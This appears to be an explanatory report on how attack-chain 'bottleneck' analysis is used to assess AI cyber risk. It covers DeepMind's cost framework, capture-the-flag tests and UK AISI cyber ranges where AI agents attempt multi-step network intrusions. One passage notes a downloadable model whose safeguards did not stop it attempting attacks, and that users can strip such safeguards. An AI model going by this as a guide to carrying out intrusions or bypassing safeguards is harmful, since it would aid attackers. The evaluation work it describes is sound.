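# Bottleneck steps in human-AI teams for hazardous tasks

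## What a bottleneck step is

A bottleneck step is the stage of a task that most limits whether, how fast or how cheaply anyone can finish it. People who assess risks from artificial intelligence (AI) apply the term to dangerous work such as breaking into computer networks, handling pathogens or writing exploits (programs that use a software flaw to gain access). Each of these is an attack chain, an ordered series of stages that an attacker must complete to cause harm. AI systems have become good at some of those stages sooner than at others.

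Suppose an AI system can carry out four stages of a five-stage chain, but the remaining one still needs a skilled person. AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. The last missing step, the only stage that a given kind of attacker still cannot complete even with AI help, seems like a natural place to set one. Whether it is a good place depends on how much protection the step gives, which in turn depends on whether it fails often, costs a lot, takes a long time or needs a human being.

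### The kill chain and ATT&CK

The older name for an attack chain, "kill chain", comes from the military. US targeting doctrine has six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) explains that they are called a chain because "any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process". Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, who worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted the idea to network intrusions. Their version has seven phases: reconnaissance (choosing and researching a target), weaponization (packing malicious code into something deliverable), delivery, exploitation (the code runs), installation (a lasting foothold), command and control (a channel back to the intruder) and actions on objectives, which usually means stealing data. The paper presents this as good news for defenders, who only have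 to stop one phase because an intruder needs all seven. Intruders can try again, however. In the paper's example campaign, the intruder reuses an exploit three months after a failed attempt, but changes the packaging and delivery route, so the defences that had worked at those two phases fail. A later mitigation still stops the attempt.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, built a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK. It sorts what intruders do into tactics (what the intruder wants at that moment, such as a lasting foothold) and techniques (ways of getting it). *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) dates the first model to September 2013 and counts 96 techniques under 9 tactics in the public release of May 2015. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques in the current catalogue for business networks, version 20 of October 2026. According to MITRE's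 *Frequently Asked Questions*, ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, unlike the kill chain's phases, and an intrusion may skip some of them. For finding bottlenecks, the number of techniques matters more than the order. Each tactic has more than fifteen techniques on average, and an intruder who fails with one can try another, so a single hard technique is not enough to make the whole stage hard.

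### Four meanings of "bottleneck"

A hypothetical attack has five stages, A to E. Attempts fail most often at C. Most of the money goes to B. D takes weeks, while the others take hours. E is quick and nearly always works, but a person has to approve it. Four analysts asked for the bottleneck could each correctly name a different stage.

The literature on AI risk mixes these meanings somewhat. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines a bottleneck as a stage that presents significant hurdles for the attacker, judged by time, effort, knowledge and scalability. That definition picks out the stage that takes the most resources, counting time as one of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises its members in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026)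 to map kill chains and find the steps that pose the greatest obstacles, which may occur at any stage. "Obstacle" could mean that attackers fail at a step or only that they need more resources to complete it. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a physical bottleneck in biological misuse is the stage least likely to succeed.

It matters which kind of bottleneck an author means, because a change that removes one kind can leave the others in place. An expensive stage shuts out poor attackers but hardly hinders a state. A slow stage gives defenders time to notice. A stage that usually fails may be only a minor obstacle if attackers lose little by failing and nobody notices, since ten independent tries with a 10% chance each produce at least one success about 65% of the time.

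"Bottleneck step" can also mean a human-gated step, which happens only if a person does it or approves it. Of the term's meanings, this one has the least to do with difficulty. A human-gated step may be the hardest part of the chain, or it may only require someone to type "yes". The stage where most attempts fail may not involve a person at all.

### Multiplying the stages

Of the four, success is the easiest to put into numbers. Each stage gets a per-stage success probability, which is the chance that it succeeds given that all earlier stages have succeeded. If the attacker needs every stage, the chance of end-to-end completion (one attempt in which the whole chain succeeds) is the product:

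P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Anterola and colleagues apply this rule to AI misuse. They point out that it is exact even if the stages are not independent, because each probability is conditional on success at the earlier stages.

Some stages have more than one way through. An intruder's first entry into a network, in their example, may come by a deceptive email or by a software flaw. If one route works with probability a and the other with probability b, and the two are independent, the stage fails only when both fail. So it succeeds with probability:

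1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If stages A to E have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is about 0.045, or roughly one success in 22 attempts. Here is how various improvements would change this result.

| Change | Chance of end-to-end completion | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.045 | 1 |
| A becomes perfect | 0.050 | 1.11 times |
| A, B, D and E all become perfect | 0.100 | 2.2 times |
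| C doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.091 | 2 times |
| C gains a second, independent route at 0.5 | 0.249 | 5.5 times |
| C becomes perfect | 0.454 | 10 times |

Perfecting A raises the total by 11%. Perfecting every stage except C only slightly more than doubles it, and the total cannot exceed 0.1 unless C improves, however good AI becomes at the other four stages.

The weakest stage, C, matters because it has the most room to improve. Every stage has the same weight in the formula, so doubling any one of them doubles the product. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so A, at 0.9, can improve by at most 11% and D by at most 43%, while C can improve tenfold.

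For a defender, no stage stands out in this way, because halving the chance of success at any stage halves the overall chance, and every stage's chance has room to fall to zero. A risk assessor who finds the stage an attacker would most like to improve has therefore not necessarily found the most cost-effective place for a safeguard.

The original route through C still fails nine times in ten after the second route is added. Someone who tested AI only on the original route would therefore report that the bottleneck still held, even though the chance of completing the chain had risen more than fivefold. Anterola and colleagues make the same point about biology, where two of the stages in their model have several substitutable routes. A single low number for such a stage understates the attacker's chance of success. The formula assumes that the routes are independent, but real routes may not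 be, since a well-defended target may resist both. The assumption makes little difference in this example. The total would be 0.23 if every success by the original route were also a success by the second, and 0.27 if the two never succeeded together.

Other assumptions can cause larger errors. The table holds the other four stages fixed while one changes, and that may be wrong when AI helps new people into the chain. Suppose D's 0.7 comes from watching experts, the only people who got past C. If AI gets novices past C, they arrive at D without the experts' skill, and 0.7 is too high for them. Anterola and colleagues deal with this in their biological model by estimating the probabilities separately for each class of attacker, since a team that clears one hard stage is more likely to clear the next. Stage probabilities don't mean very much unless the attacker is specified.

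Errors in the probabilities also multiply, so if an analyst sets each of the five 10% too high, the product is 61% too high. In one intrusion chain that Anterola and colleagues examined, varying the probabilities of only two stages within plausible ranges changed the product from about 0.05 to about 0.12.

The last missing step is the extreme case, in which one stage has a success rate of zero. The product of the stages' success rates is then also zero, so progress on the other stages doesn't help the attacker. But it is hard to establish by testing that a success rate is zero. If the true rate is 25%, about one in eighteen series of ten tests will still contain no successes. A handful of failures is therefore consistent with AI being unable to do the stage or succeeding at it fairly often.

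### When the limit is time

Speed also has a ceiling, described by Amdahl's law. Amdahl (1967) argued against the view that the future lay in wiring many processors together. He had noticed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for data housekeeping, which seemed to need doing in sequence. He estimated that even in a favourable setting that cut this share by half or a little more, housekeeping alone would limit a machine to five to seven times the sequential rate, however much parallel hardware anyone added.

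In the modern form of Amdahl's law, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. Suppose an attack chain takes 100 days, and AI can speed up 90 of them. If AI does that part ten times faster, the 90 days shrink to 9 and the chain takes 19 days, which is a little over five times faster. Even if AI did that part instantly, the other 10 days would remain, so speeding up the automated part can't make the whole chain more than ten times faster.

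This is a limit on how quickly one job can be finished, which people sometimes confuse with a limit on how many jobs an attacker can run at once. If the remaining ten days are spent waiting, say for a victim to open a message, a hundred attacks can wait at the same time. If those days require an expert's undivided attention, that expert can finish only about 36 attacks a year, however much AI helps with the other steps. A slow stage therefore limits risk far more when it takes up a scarce person's time than when it only involves waiting.

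Amdahl also suggested that bottlenecks need not be permanent. He wrote that it is difficult to foresee how people will get past the existing ones, since "if it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks," but that historically people had overcome the successive obstacles.

### The O-ring model

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) gives an economic version of the product rule. It is named after the seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components but exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the launch temperature. In the model, a product needs n tasks, and each worker has a quality q, the average share of the product's value that survives their work. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together, so one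 badly done task reduces the value of everyone else's work.

Improving one stage raises the chance of completion more when the other stages are more likely to succeed. In the worked example, raising stage C's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 4.5 percentage points to the chance of completion. If the other four stages were certain to succeed, the same improvement would add 10 points. So as AI takes over the easier stages, an attacker has more reason to spend effort on the hard one.

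Kremer also assumed that quantity cannot replace quality within a chain, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. This limit only partly applies to attackers, because they can run the whole chain again. Risk models therefore use expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm of each success. With a 0.045 chance of success, an attacker needs about 22 attempts per success, and after the second route opens, about four. Repetition is a poor substitute for quality, though, when a failed attempt alerts the target or uses up material that is hard to get.

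The order of the stages affects how much work a failure wastes, though it doesn't change the product. A failure at the last stage wastes all the earlier work, so in a sequential variant of the model the most skilled workers end up at the last stages. Rembrandt, for example, left the canvas and most of the figure to assistants and painted the face and hands himself. A group of attackers with one expert and plenty of AI would have the same reason to keep the expert for the late stages. If they did, finding a person at those stages would be weak evidence about what AI can do.

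*O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, is a recent extension in which a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks and, when a machine takes over some of them, spends the freed time on the rest. In the worked example, C's 0.1 may therefore rise even if no AI ever works on C, because the person who does it no longer has to do A, B, D and E. An assessor who measured people's performance at C before AI arrived would then underestimate how well they do it afterward.

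### Why a person is still there

When a step still needs a human, there are three quite different reasons why it might, and they have different futures.

A step may be a bottleneck because the AI is unable to do it. Command and control was such a step for software in 2011. The malware that Hutchins and colleagues studied required manual interaction, and once the channel was open, the intruders had "hands on the keyboard" inside the victim's network. This kind of limit lasts until a more capable system appears, and outsiders may not hear when that happens.

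The step may be physical, such as obtaining, handling or transporting a material, which a language model cannot do itself. Anterola and colleagues use this to contrast cyberattacks with biological misuse. In biology, some stages mainly require information, while others involve physical barriers or tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Tacit knowledge falls somewhere between inability and physicality. An AI system that cannot hold a pipette might still coach the person who does. That would raise the stage's chance of success, so a human-gated step can become easier even though a person still has to do it.

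People may also choose to keep the decision themselves. *Augment Engineering* (2026), a proposal for organising professional work across several AI tools, has a person review the output wherever one tool hands over to another. The proposal applies Amdahl's law to this review and treats it as a deliberate lower limit on how long the work takes. Criminals and spies may also have reasons to keep such a review, such as avoiding notice or choosing which victims are worth the trouble.

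Economics can also determine which steps a person does. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that must all be completed. A step is manual if a person does it alone, augmented if a person uses AI and checks the output, and automated if the AI's output goes straight into the next AI step. Manual and augmented steps are human-gated as this report uses the term. A person checks only the end of an unbroken run of AI steps, so putting a human in the middle adds a checkpoint. It can therefore be more economical to give AI a step that people do better, to keep the run unbroken. In data on occupations and business processes, Demirer and colleagues found that AI is more likely to perform a step when it also performs the neighbouring ones. Those data cover lawful office work, and attackers may organise themselves differently.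 But if the same logic applies to them, AI can replace a person at one step because it improved at the steps on either side.

The chosen gate is the least reliable of the three for limiting risk, because whoever put the person there can remove them in an afternoon without a new model, and tests of AI capability won't show any change. It is also hard to tell a chosen gate from a necessary one using records of past attacks, since a log in which a human approved every stage looks the same in both cases. A more direct test is to remove the person and let the system attempt the stage alone. If the system succeeds, the human was there by choice, but a failure applies only to that system with the tools and budget it had.

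## Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks in cyberattacks

In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a four-step method for finding the bottlenecks in cyberattacks. An assessor first picks a set of attack chains that represent what attackers really do, then finds the bottlenecks, which are the stages that take the most resources, whether or not attempts tend to fail there. The third step is to build tests of whether an AI model can do the work of those stages. The last is to run the tests and turn the results into a "cost differential score", which measures how much cheaper the model could make the attacks.

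### Why they measured cost

AI companies were already testing their models on hacking tasks, but Rodriguez and colleagues thought defenders couldn't use the results to decide what to do. A high score at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) shows that a model has that skill, but a company's security team can't tell from the score whether to expect more attacks, or what kind to expect.

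Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger from AI in cyberattacks is a "cost collapse", a steep fall in the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or require great skill. For example, finding a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, can take an expert months. The expense of such work has mostly limited complex attacks to well-funded groups.

Measuring cost can also reveal harm from AI that gives criminals no new abilities. Criminals could write convincing scam emails long before language models existed, but if AI writes them at a hundredth of the price, criminals will probably send many more. In the formula for expected harm, the number of attempts goes up while the chance of success stays the same.

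The paper compares the plan to measuring inflation. Evaluators would price the same "basket of cyber goods" whenever a new model came out, just as statisticians price the same basket of goods every month.

### Filling the basket

To choose the attacks, the team reviewed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued from over 20 countries. The attackers often wanted ordinary help, such as reading up on published flaws, fixing scripts, inventing company profiles or making a fraudulent email more persuasive. The team also used incident records from Mandiant, Google's breach-response business, and a public list of major attacks.

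Google DeepMind chose seven kinds of attack: phishing (deceptive messages), malware, denial of service (overloading a service until it stops working), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting traffic between two parties), zero-day attacks, SQL injection and cross-site scripting (the last two are ways of abusing websites). It chose them based on how common each attack is, how much damage it does and how likely AI is to help with it.

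That last criterion fits badly with the inflation analogy. If statisticians filled their basket with goods whose prices they expected to fall, the index would understate the inflation shoppers experienced. A basket of attacks chosen partly because AI should help with them is a sensible place to look for AI's effects, but it would similarly exaggerate how much cheaper cyberattacks had become overall.

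The 12,000 records are also limited because they show what attackers asked an AI system for, not what helped them. The paper describes its misuse data as Gemini activity by known hacking groups, so the data would exclude groups that Google hadn't spotted or that used other companies' models.

### Pricing thirteen past attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks in two ways. They first listed candidates for each kind of attack, using Mandiant's reconstructions of real breaches. These lists are too long to narrow the search much. The malware list includes development, avoiding detection, delivery, staying on the machine and communicating with it, which is most of the attack chain.

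The second method was a small expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical estimates from specialists. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated the time and money needed to repeat thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onward, including Stuxnet, WannaCry, NotPetya and the Equifax breach. They were to assume that a Google security expert of median skill was doing the work without AI. Each expert took two attacks and estimated a range for the days of work and a range for direct expenses, such as hardware, for every phase. Seven attacks got two estimates and six got one. The experts then commented on each other's estimates and could revise their own where two of them had assessed the same attack.

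The team converted days of work into money at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
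| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

Weaponization was the most common bottleneck and took the largest share of the cost on average. Its average cost equaled about five months of the assumed salary. Reconnaissance came second. In the large data breaches, costs were spread more evenly across the phases.

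The 10% threshold for calling a phase a bottleneck is low. If an attack's costs were spread evenly across the seven phases, each phase would account for about 14%, and all seven would be bottlenecks. The experts' numbers produced 34 bottlenecks in thirteen attacks, an average of about 2.6 each.

SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign and one of the best-known attacks on the list, accounts for most of the last row. Without it, the average cost of actions on objectives drops from $525,000 to $16,500. The average shares in the table add up to about 100%, which suggests that they cover all thirteen attacks. If so, actions on objectives made up about 97% of the cost of SolarWinds, or about $6.6 million. An assessor who relied on the averages and watched only weaponization would have missed nearly all of that attack's cost.

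Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that estimating these costs is subjective and depends on context. The estimates depend heavily on who the attacker is assumed to be. A median Google expert can presumably complete every phase, so each phase has a finite cost. A novice may be unable to complete weaponization however much they spend, and AI that makes it possible would do far more than save five months' salary. The results also depend on the assumed salary. For a gang that pays its people a tenth as much, labour would be a smaller share of the total cost and purchases a larger share.

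All thirteen attacks did great damage or could have. Attacks that failed early aren't on the list, so the exercise can't show where attackers usually fail.

### How much a cheaper stage can save

Costs add up across stages instead of multiplying as success rates do, so reducing them has a less dramatic effect. For an attack with the average cost shares in the table, if AI made weaponization free, the attack would still cost 64% as much as before, and a fixed budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attempts. If reconnaissance were free as well, the budget would pay for 2.2 times as many. Amdahl's law applies again, with money in place of time, so the cost of the whole attack would collapse only if AI saved money in most stages, including the cheap ones.

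An attacker also cares how many of those attempts work:

Expected successes = (budget ÷ cost per attempt) × chance of success per attempt

The installation and command-and-control stages together account for just under 10% of the average cost, so making both free would allow only about 11% more attempts on the same budget. But suppose that defenders catch most intruders at these stages, and that better concealment raises the chance of getting through from 30% to 60%. The attacker's expected successes would double, with little change in the cost per attempt. A method that ranks stages by cost would still put these two near the bottom.

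### Fifty challenges for Gemini 2.0 Flash

The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into something to find a hidden piece of text. The challenges came from the private library of Pattern Labs, a company that builds security evaluations, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. It got a goal, a description of the environment and 30 turns, each limited to one command.

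It solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including both "strawman" challenges (which only checked that it could follow instructions), 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30% in malware development, 11% in information gathering and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that Gemini 2.0 Flash couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI of the time mostly added speed and scale. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion about the other models of the time, at least when used in isolation. These results are now dated, since Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, says that Google's strongest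 model as of October 2026 has state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities.

The percentages by skill look more precise than they are. If each challenge belongs to one skill group, only one split fits both the percentages and the totals: 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. One more success would have doubled the score for information gathering. The gap between operational security and exploitation is the widest of six possible comparisons, and it would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the model were equally good at both. Differences in difficulty could also explain part of this gap, but the paper reports results by skill and by difficulty only separately, so readers can't check.

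The model's strongest result was in operational security, which Rodriguez and colleagues link mainly to later phases such as installation and command and control, the two cheapest in the expert survey. They argue that evaluators have neglected evasion and persistence (keeping long-term access to a system), where AI shows significant potential. They may well be right, but only if concealment makes attacks more likely to succeed, because the survey suggests there is little money to save in those phases. They say the same about reconnaissance, where the model solved one challenge in nine. The record of attackers already using AI for research is better evidence for that claim.

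The model's mistakes differed considerably from a human expert's. It got command options wrong, invented parameters, fell back on generic strategies, and sometimes got stuck repeating small variations on a failed attempt. The authors suggest that it did better at operational security because those tasks depended less on long sequences of perfect syntax. An experienced intruder rarely gives up on a network because of a mistyped option. The survey found where human attackers spend their effort, but AI may not find the same stages hard.

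### From a solved challenge to a saving

The framework lists four ways to measure a saving: how long the AI takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the task across many targets. The Gemini test measured how often the model succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues also drew a heat map of the potential savings at each phase, but the paper gives no cost differential score.

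A success rate alone isn't enough to calculate how much time an AI saves an attacker. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, and setting up the AI and checking its work takes one. If the AI succeeds 40% of the time and the person does the rest, the average task takes 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 hours, a saving of 30%. At a 6% success rate, it takes 10.4 hours, so the attacker would be slightly better off without the AI. If setup and checking take four hours, even a 40% success rate saves no time. The AI saves time only if its success rate is higher than the supervision time divided by the time the person would need alone.

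This simple version leaves out partial progress, so an AI that does half the work of a challenge but fails to finish scores zero. The limit of 30 commands probably also made the model look weaker, since a real attacker could let it continue. Other features of the test make the model look stronger. Success is easy to recognize in a capture-the-flag exercise, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that the model is told exactly what to look for, while a real attacker faces more ambiguity. A success rate alone doesn't show which of these errors is larger.

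Researchers could close much of this gap by timing skilled people on the same challenges with and without the model, then applying the time saved to each phase's share of the cost. The result would be close to the promised score but would share every weakness of the cost estimates.

### What other assessors took from it

In its February 2026 report, the Forum recommends bottleneck analysis as part of threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse a model and how. It advises developers to begin with the worst outcomes, perhaps by studying past disasters such as NotPetya, and to state their assumptions about the attacker's skills, tools and resources. Developers should then trace the attack and find the stages where AI help would be necessary or a significant advantage. The Forum suggests concentrating safeguards on those stages, linking each threat to a test of the model, and revising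 the analysis as attackers change their methods.

The report also recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test for capabilities that experts believe would remove an obstacle to severe harm. It lists five tasks on which a model might do significantly better than other available resources:

- planning an attack
- discovering a new zero-day exploit
- developing complex malware
- gaining further access inside a system
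- attacking a well-defended target autonomously

The last of these is a whole attack chain, so a model that could do it would have no bottleneck left for that kind of target. Evasion and persistence, which the DeepMind team thought evaluators were neglecting, don't have their own entries. Expert belief about what holds attackers back has replaced the estimates of days and dollars. The comparison with other resources makes this a test of uplift, or how much better people do with AI than without it. The Forum acknowledges that its members haven't agreed on how much uplift counts as "significant".

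Google is a member of the Forum, so the report isn't independent evidence that the method works. The report's table of company thresholds shows that the idea of bottlenecks has had little effect on when companies act. Of the six companies listed, only OpenAI uses the word "bottlenecks" in its threshold.

Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for cyber risk when it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This threshold doesn't mention attack stages or costs. Cost can still affect expected harm by changing the number of attempts, but the framework has no formula for calculating that effect. Google says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework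 v3.1*, criticized the framework's reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

At Google, the 2025 method continues most clearly in the practice of deriving tests from threat models. The company runs "early warning evaluations" based on specific attack scenarios and sets an alert threshold below the critical level so that it has time to respond. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary of Google's document, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber risk but not the critical level. The cybersecurity chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise begins with threat models and then gives the assessment against the critical level.

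Outside the companies, the attack chain has been taken up more widely than the costing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adapts its diagram of the chain from Rodriguez and colleagues. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes how to decide which requests a model should refuse, discusses attack-chain bottlenecks as related work but scores requests differently. Two of its measures, how far a request would advance an attack and how much skill the work requires, are close to the idea of a bottleneck.

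In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still listed "capability bottleneck analysis" among its suggested projects. It also proposed a shared dataset of past cyber operations that would record, in a standard format, the attackers' capabilities and constraints, the defences they met and the outcome. If the dataset included failed operations, researchers could compare the stages where attackers spend the most resources with the stages where defenders stop them.

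## Cyber ranges that show where AI agents stop

A cyber range, a simulated computer network built for testing attackers or defenders, can supply some of the missing evidence about where attacks fail. Evaluators set up an attack chain in the network, have an AI agent (a model that runs commands and reacts to the results on its own) attempt it, and count the steps the agent completes. In these tests, the bottleneck step is the step where an agent working alone stops making progress.

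Most of the public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its evaluators first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges, similar to the ones Google DeepMind gave Gemini. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the evaluators moved to ranges because those challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and poorly represented defenders who monitor their networks.

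### Two simulated networks

In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested models on two AISI ranges. "The Last Ones" is a corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack chain. According to The Decoder, the agent starts without login details and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move through the network and reach a protected database. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. It combines ordinary IT with operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.

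Counting steps can separate agents that would both score zero on a pass-or-fail test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models that anyone can download with models that stay on their developers' servers. In its tests, GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones, about a third of the way through the chain, and then stalled. Opus 4.6 usually got further, averaging 16 steps, but neither model ever finished.

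### The first study

Folkerts and colleagues tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. They limited each run to a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The best run completed 22 steps. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps out of seven, and no run completed more than three.

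An agent that has completed two thirds of the steps may have done less than half of the work, because the steps differ in length. The best run completed 22 steps, or 69% of the chain, but Folkerts and colleagues estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole chain, or 43%. That averages about 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each remaining one.

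The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. AISI's later publications estimate 20 hours for the same 32-step chain without explaining the change, and neither estimate is obviously better. The difference doesn't affect where agents stop, but it changes how much a completed run is worth. At the salary Google DeepMind assumed in its cost survey, $500,000 a year or roughly $250 an hour, the chain represents $3,500 of expert work at 14 hours and $5,000 at 20.

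### The first completed runs

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it completed the whole chain in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It did not finish Cooling Tower.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. Early accounts of AISI's test, including Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives the figure as 3 of 10, again with no explanation of the change. By then AISI had also tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development). It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.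 Anyone who reassessed risk only when a company announced a new model would have missed this improvement.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If both checkpoints had the same 45% chance of finishing The Last Ones, a gap of three or more completions between them would occur about 26% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is more convincing because no model had finished it before.

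Early checkpoints of Mythos 5, Anthropic's next model, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts but never finished Cooling Tower, according to findings that AISI contributed to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. They reached two of Cooling Tower's operational technology milestones and none of the other five. AISI didn't give the number of attempts at Cooling Tower, but if there were ten, a model with a true success rate of 30% would fail all of them only about 3% of the time. Mythos Preview's true rate could easily be lower than 30%, though, so Mythos 5 may have been worse at this range or only unluckier. Newer models do sometimes get worse at particular tasks, so a model can fail at a step that its predecessor completed. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a study of how token limits affect test results, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30%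 of tasks, depending on the test suite.

In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. Four of the closed models had finished the range by then, and the best of them did so in 7 of 10 attempts.

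Kimi K3's single completed run matters more than its low success rate suggests, because Moonshot had announced that it would let anyone download the model. Developers of closed models can monitor and ban users, but nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks even without being removed. The first completed run by a closed model came only about three months before the first by a model that was about to become downloadable, so the last missing step in this chain held back attackers without access to the best closed models for about three months longer.

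### Where the unfinished runs stopped

The published averages include completed runs, so they don't show where the unfinished runs ended. But readers can calculate the average for the unfinished runs using the number of completions.

| Model and token limit | Average steps, all runs | Completed runs | Average steps, unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10 million | 1.7 | None | 1.7 |
| Opus 4.6, 10 million | 9.8 | None | 9.8 |
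| GLM-5.2, 100 million | 11 | None | 11 |
| Opus 4.6, 100 million | 16 | None | 16 |
| Kimi K3, 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 | About 15 |
| Mythos Preview (April), 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 | About 18 |

Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview differ considerably in their overall results, but the unfinished runs of all three ended, on average, around the middle of the chain. This may be because the middle contains a difficult stretch and agents that get through it have a good chance of finishing. The averages aren't enough to confirm this, since some runs may have ended at step 8 and others at step 25.

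The early steps seem to be easier than the later ones, at least for Mythos Preview and Kimi K3, because their unfinished runs got further than they would if every step were about equally hard. If all 32 steps had the same chance of success, a 30% completion rate would require about 96.3% at each one, and unfinished runs would end after 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's unfinished runs lasted about 18. The same calculation for Kimi K3 predicts 10, and its unfinished runs lasted about 15.

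By the same arithmetic, a small difference in per-step success makes a large difference in how often an agent completes a long chain. If the steps are equally hard, an agent that succeeds at each step 93% of the time completes the chain 10% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 98.4% of the time completes it 60% of the time. An evaluator who tested the steps one at a time might think the two agents were nearly the same.

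### How the token limit moves the stalling point

Folkerts and colleagues found that the number of steps agents completed rose roughly with the logarithm of the token limit, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps. They saw no sign of a plateau up to 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6 gained about six steps from the tenfold increase they tested. Mythos Preview, announced two months after Opus 4.6 came out, completed about six more steps than Opus 4.6 when both had 100 million tokens.

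A low token limit can make a last missing step appear where none exists. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so at the first study's limit of 10 million, even a model able to complete the chain would have appeared stuck partway through. This affects long tasks most, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time the task would take a person, from millions for an hour of expert work to billions for a week.

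On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so an evaluator who fixes the limit to keep results comparable will underestimate the newest models most.

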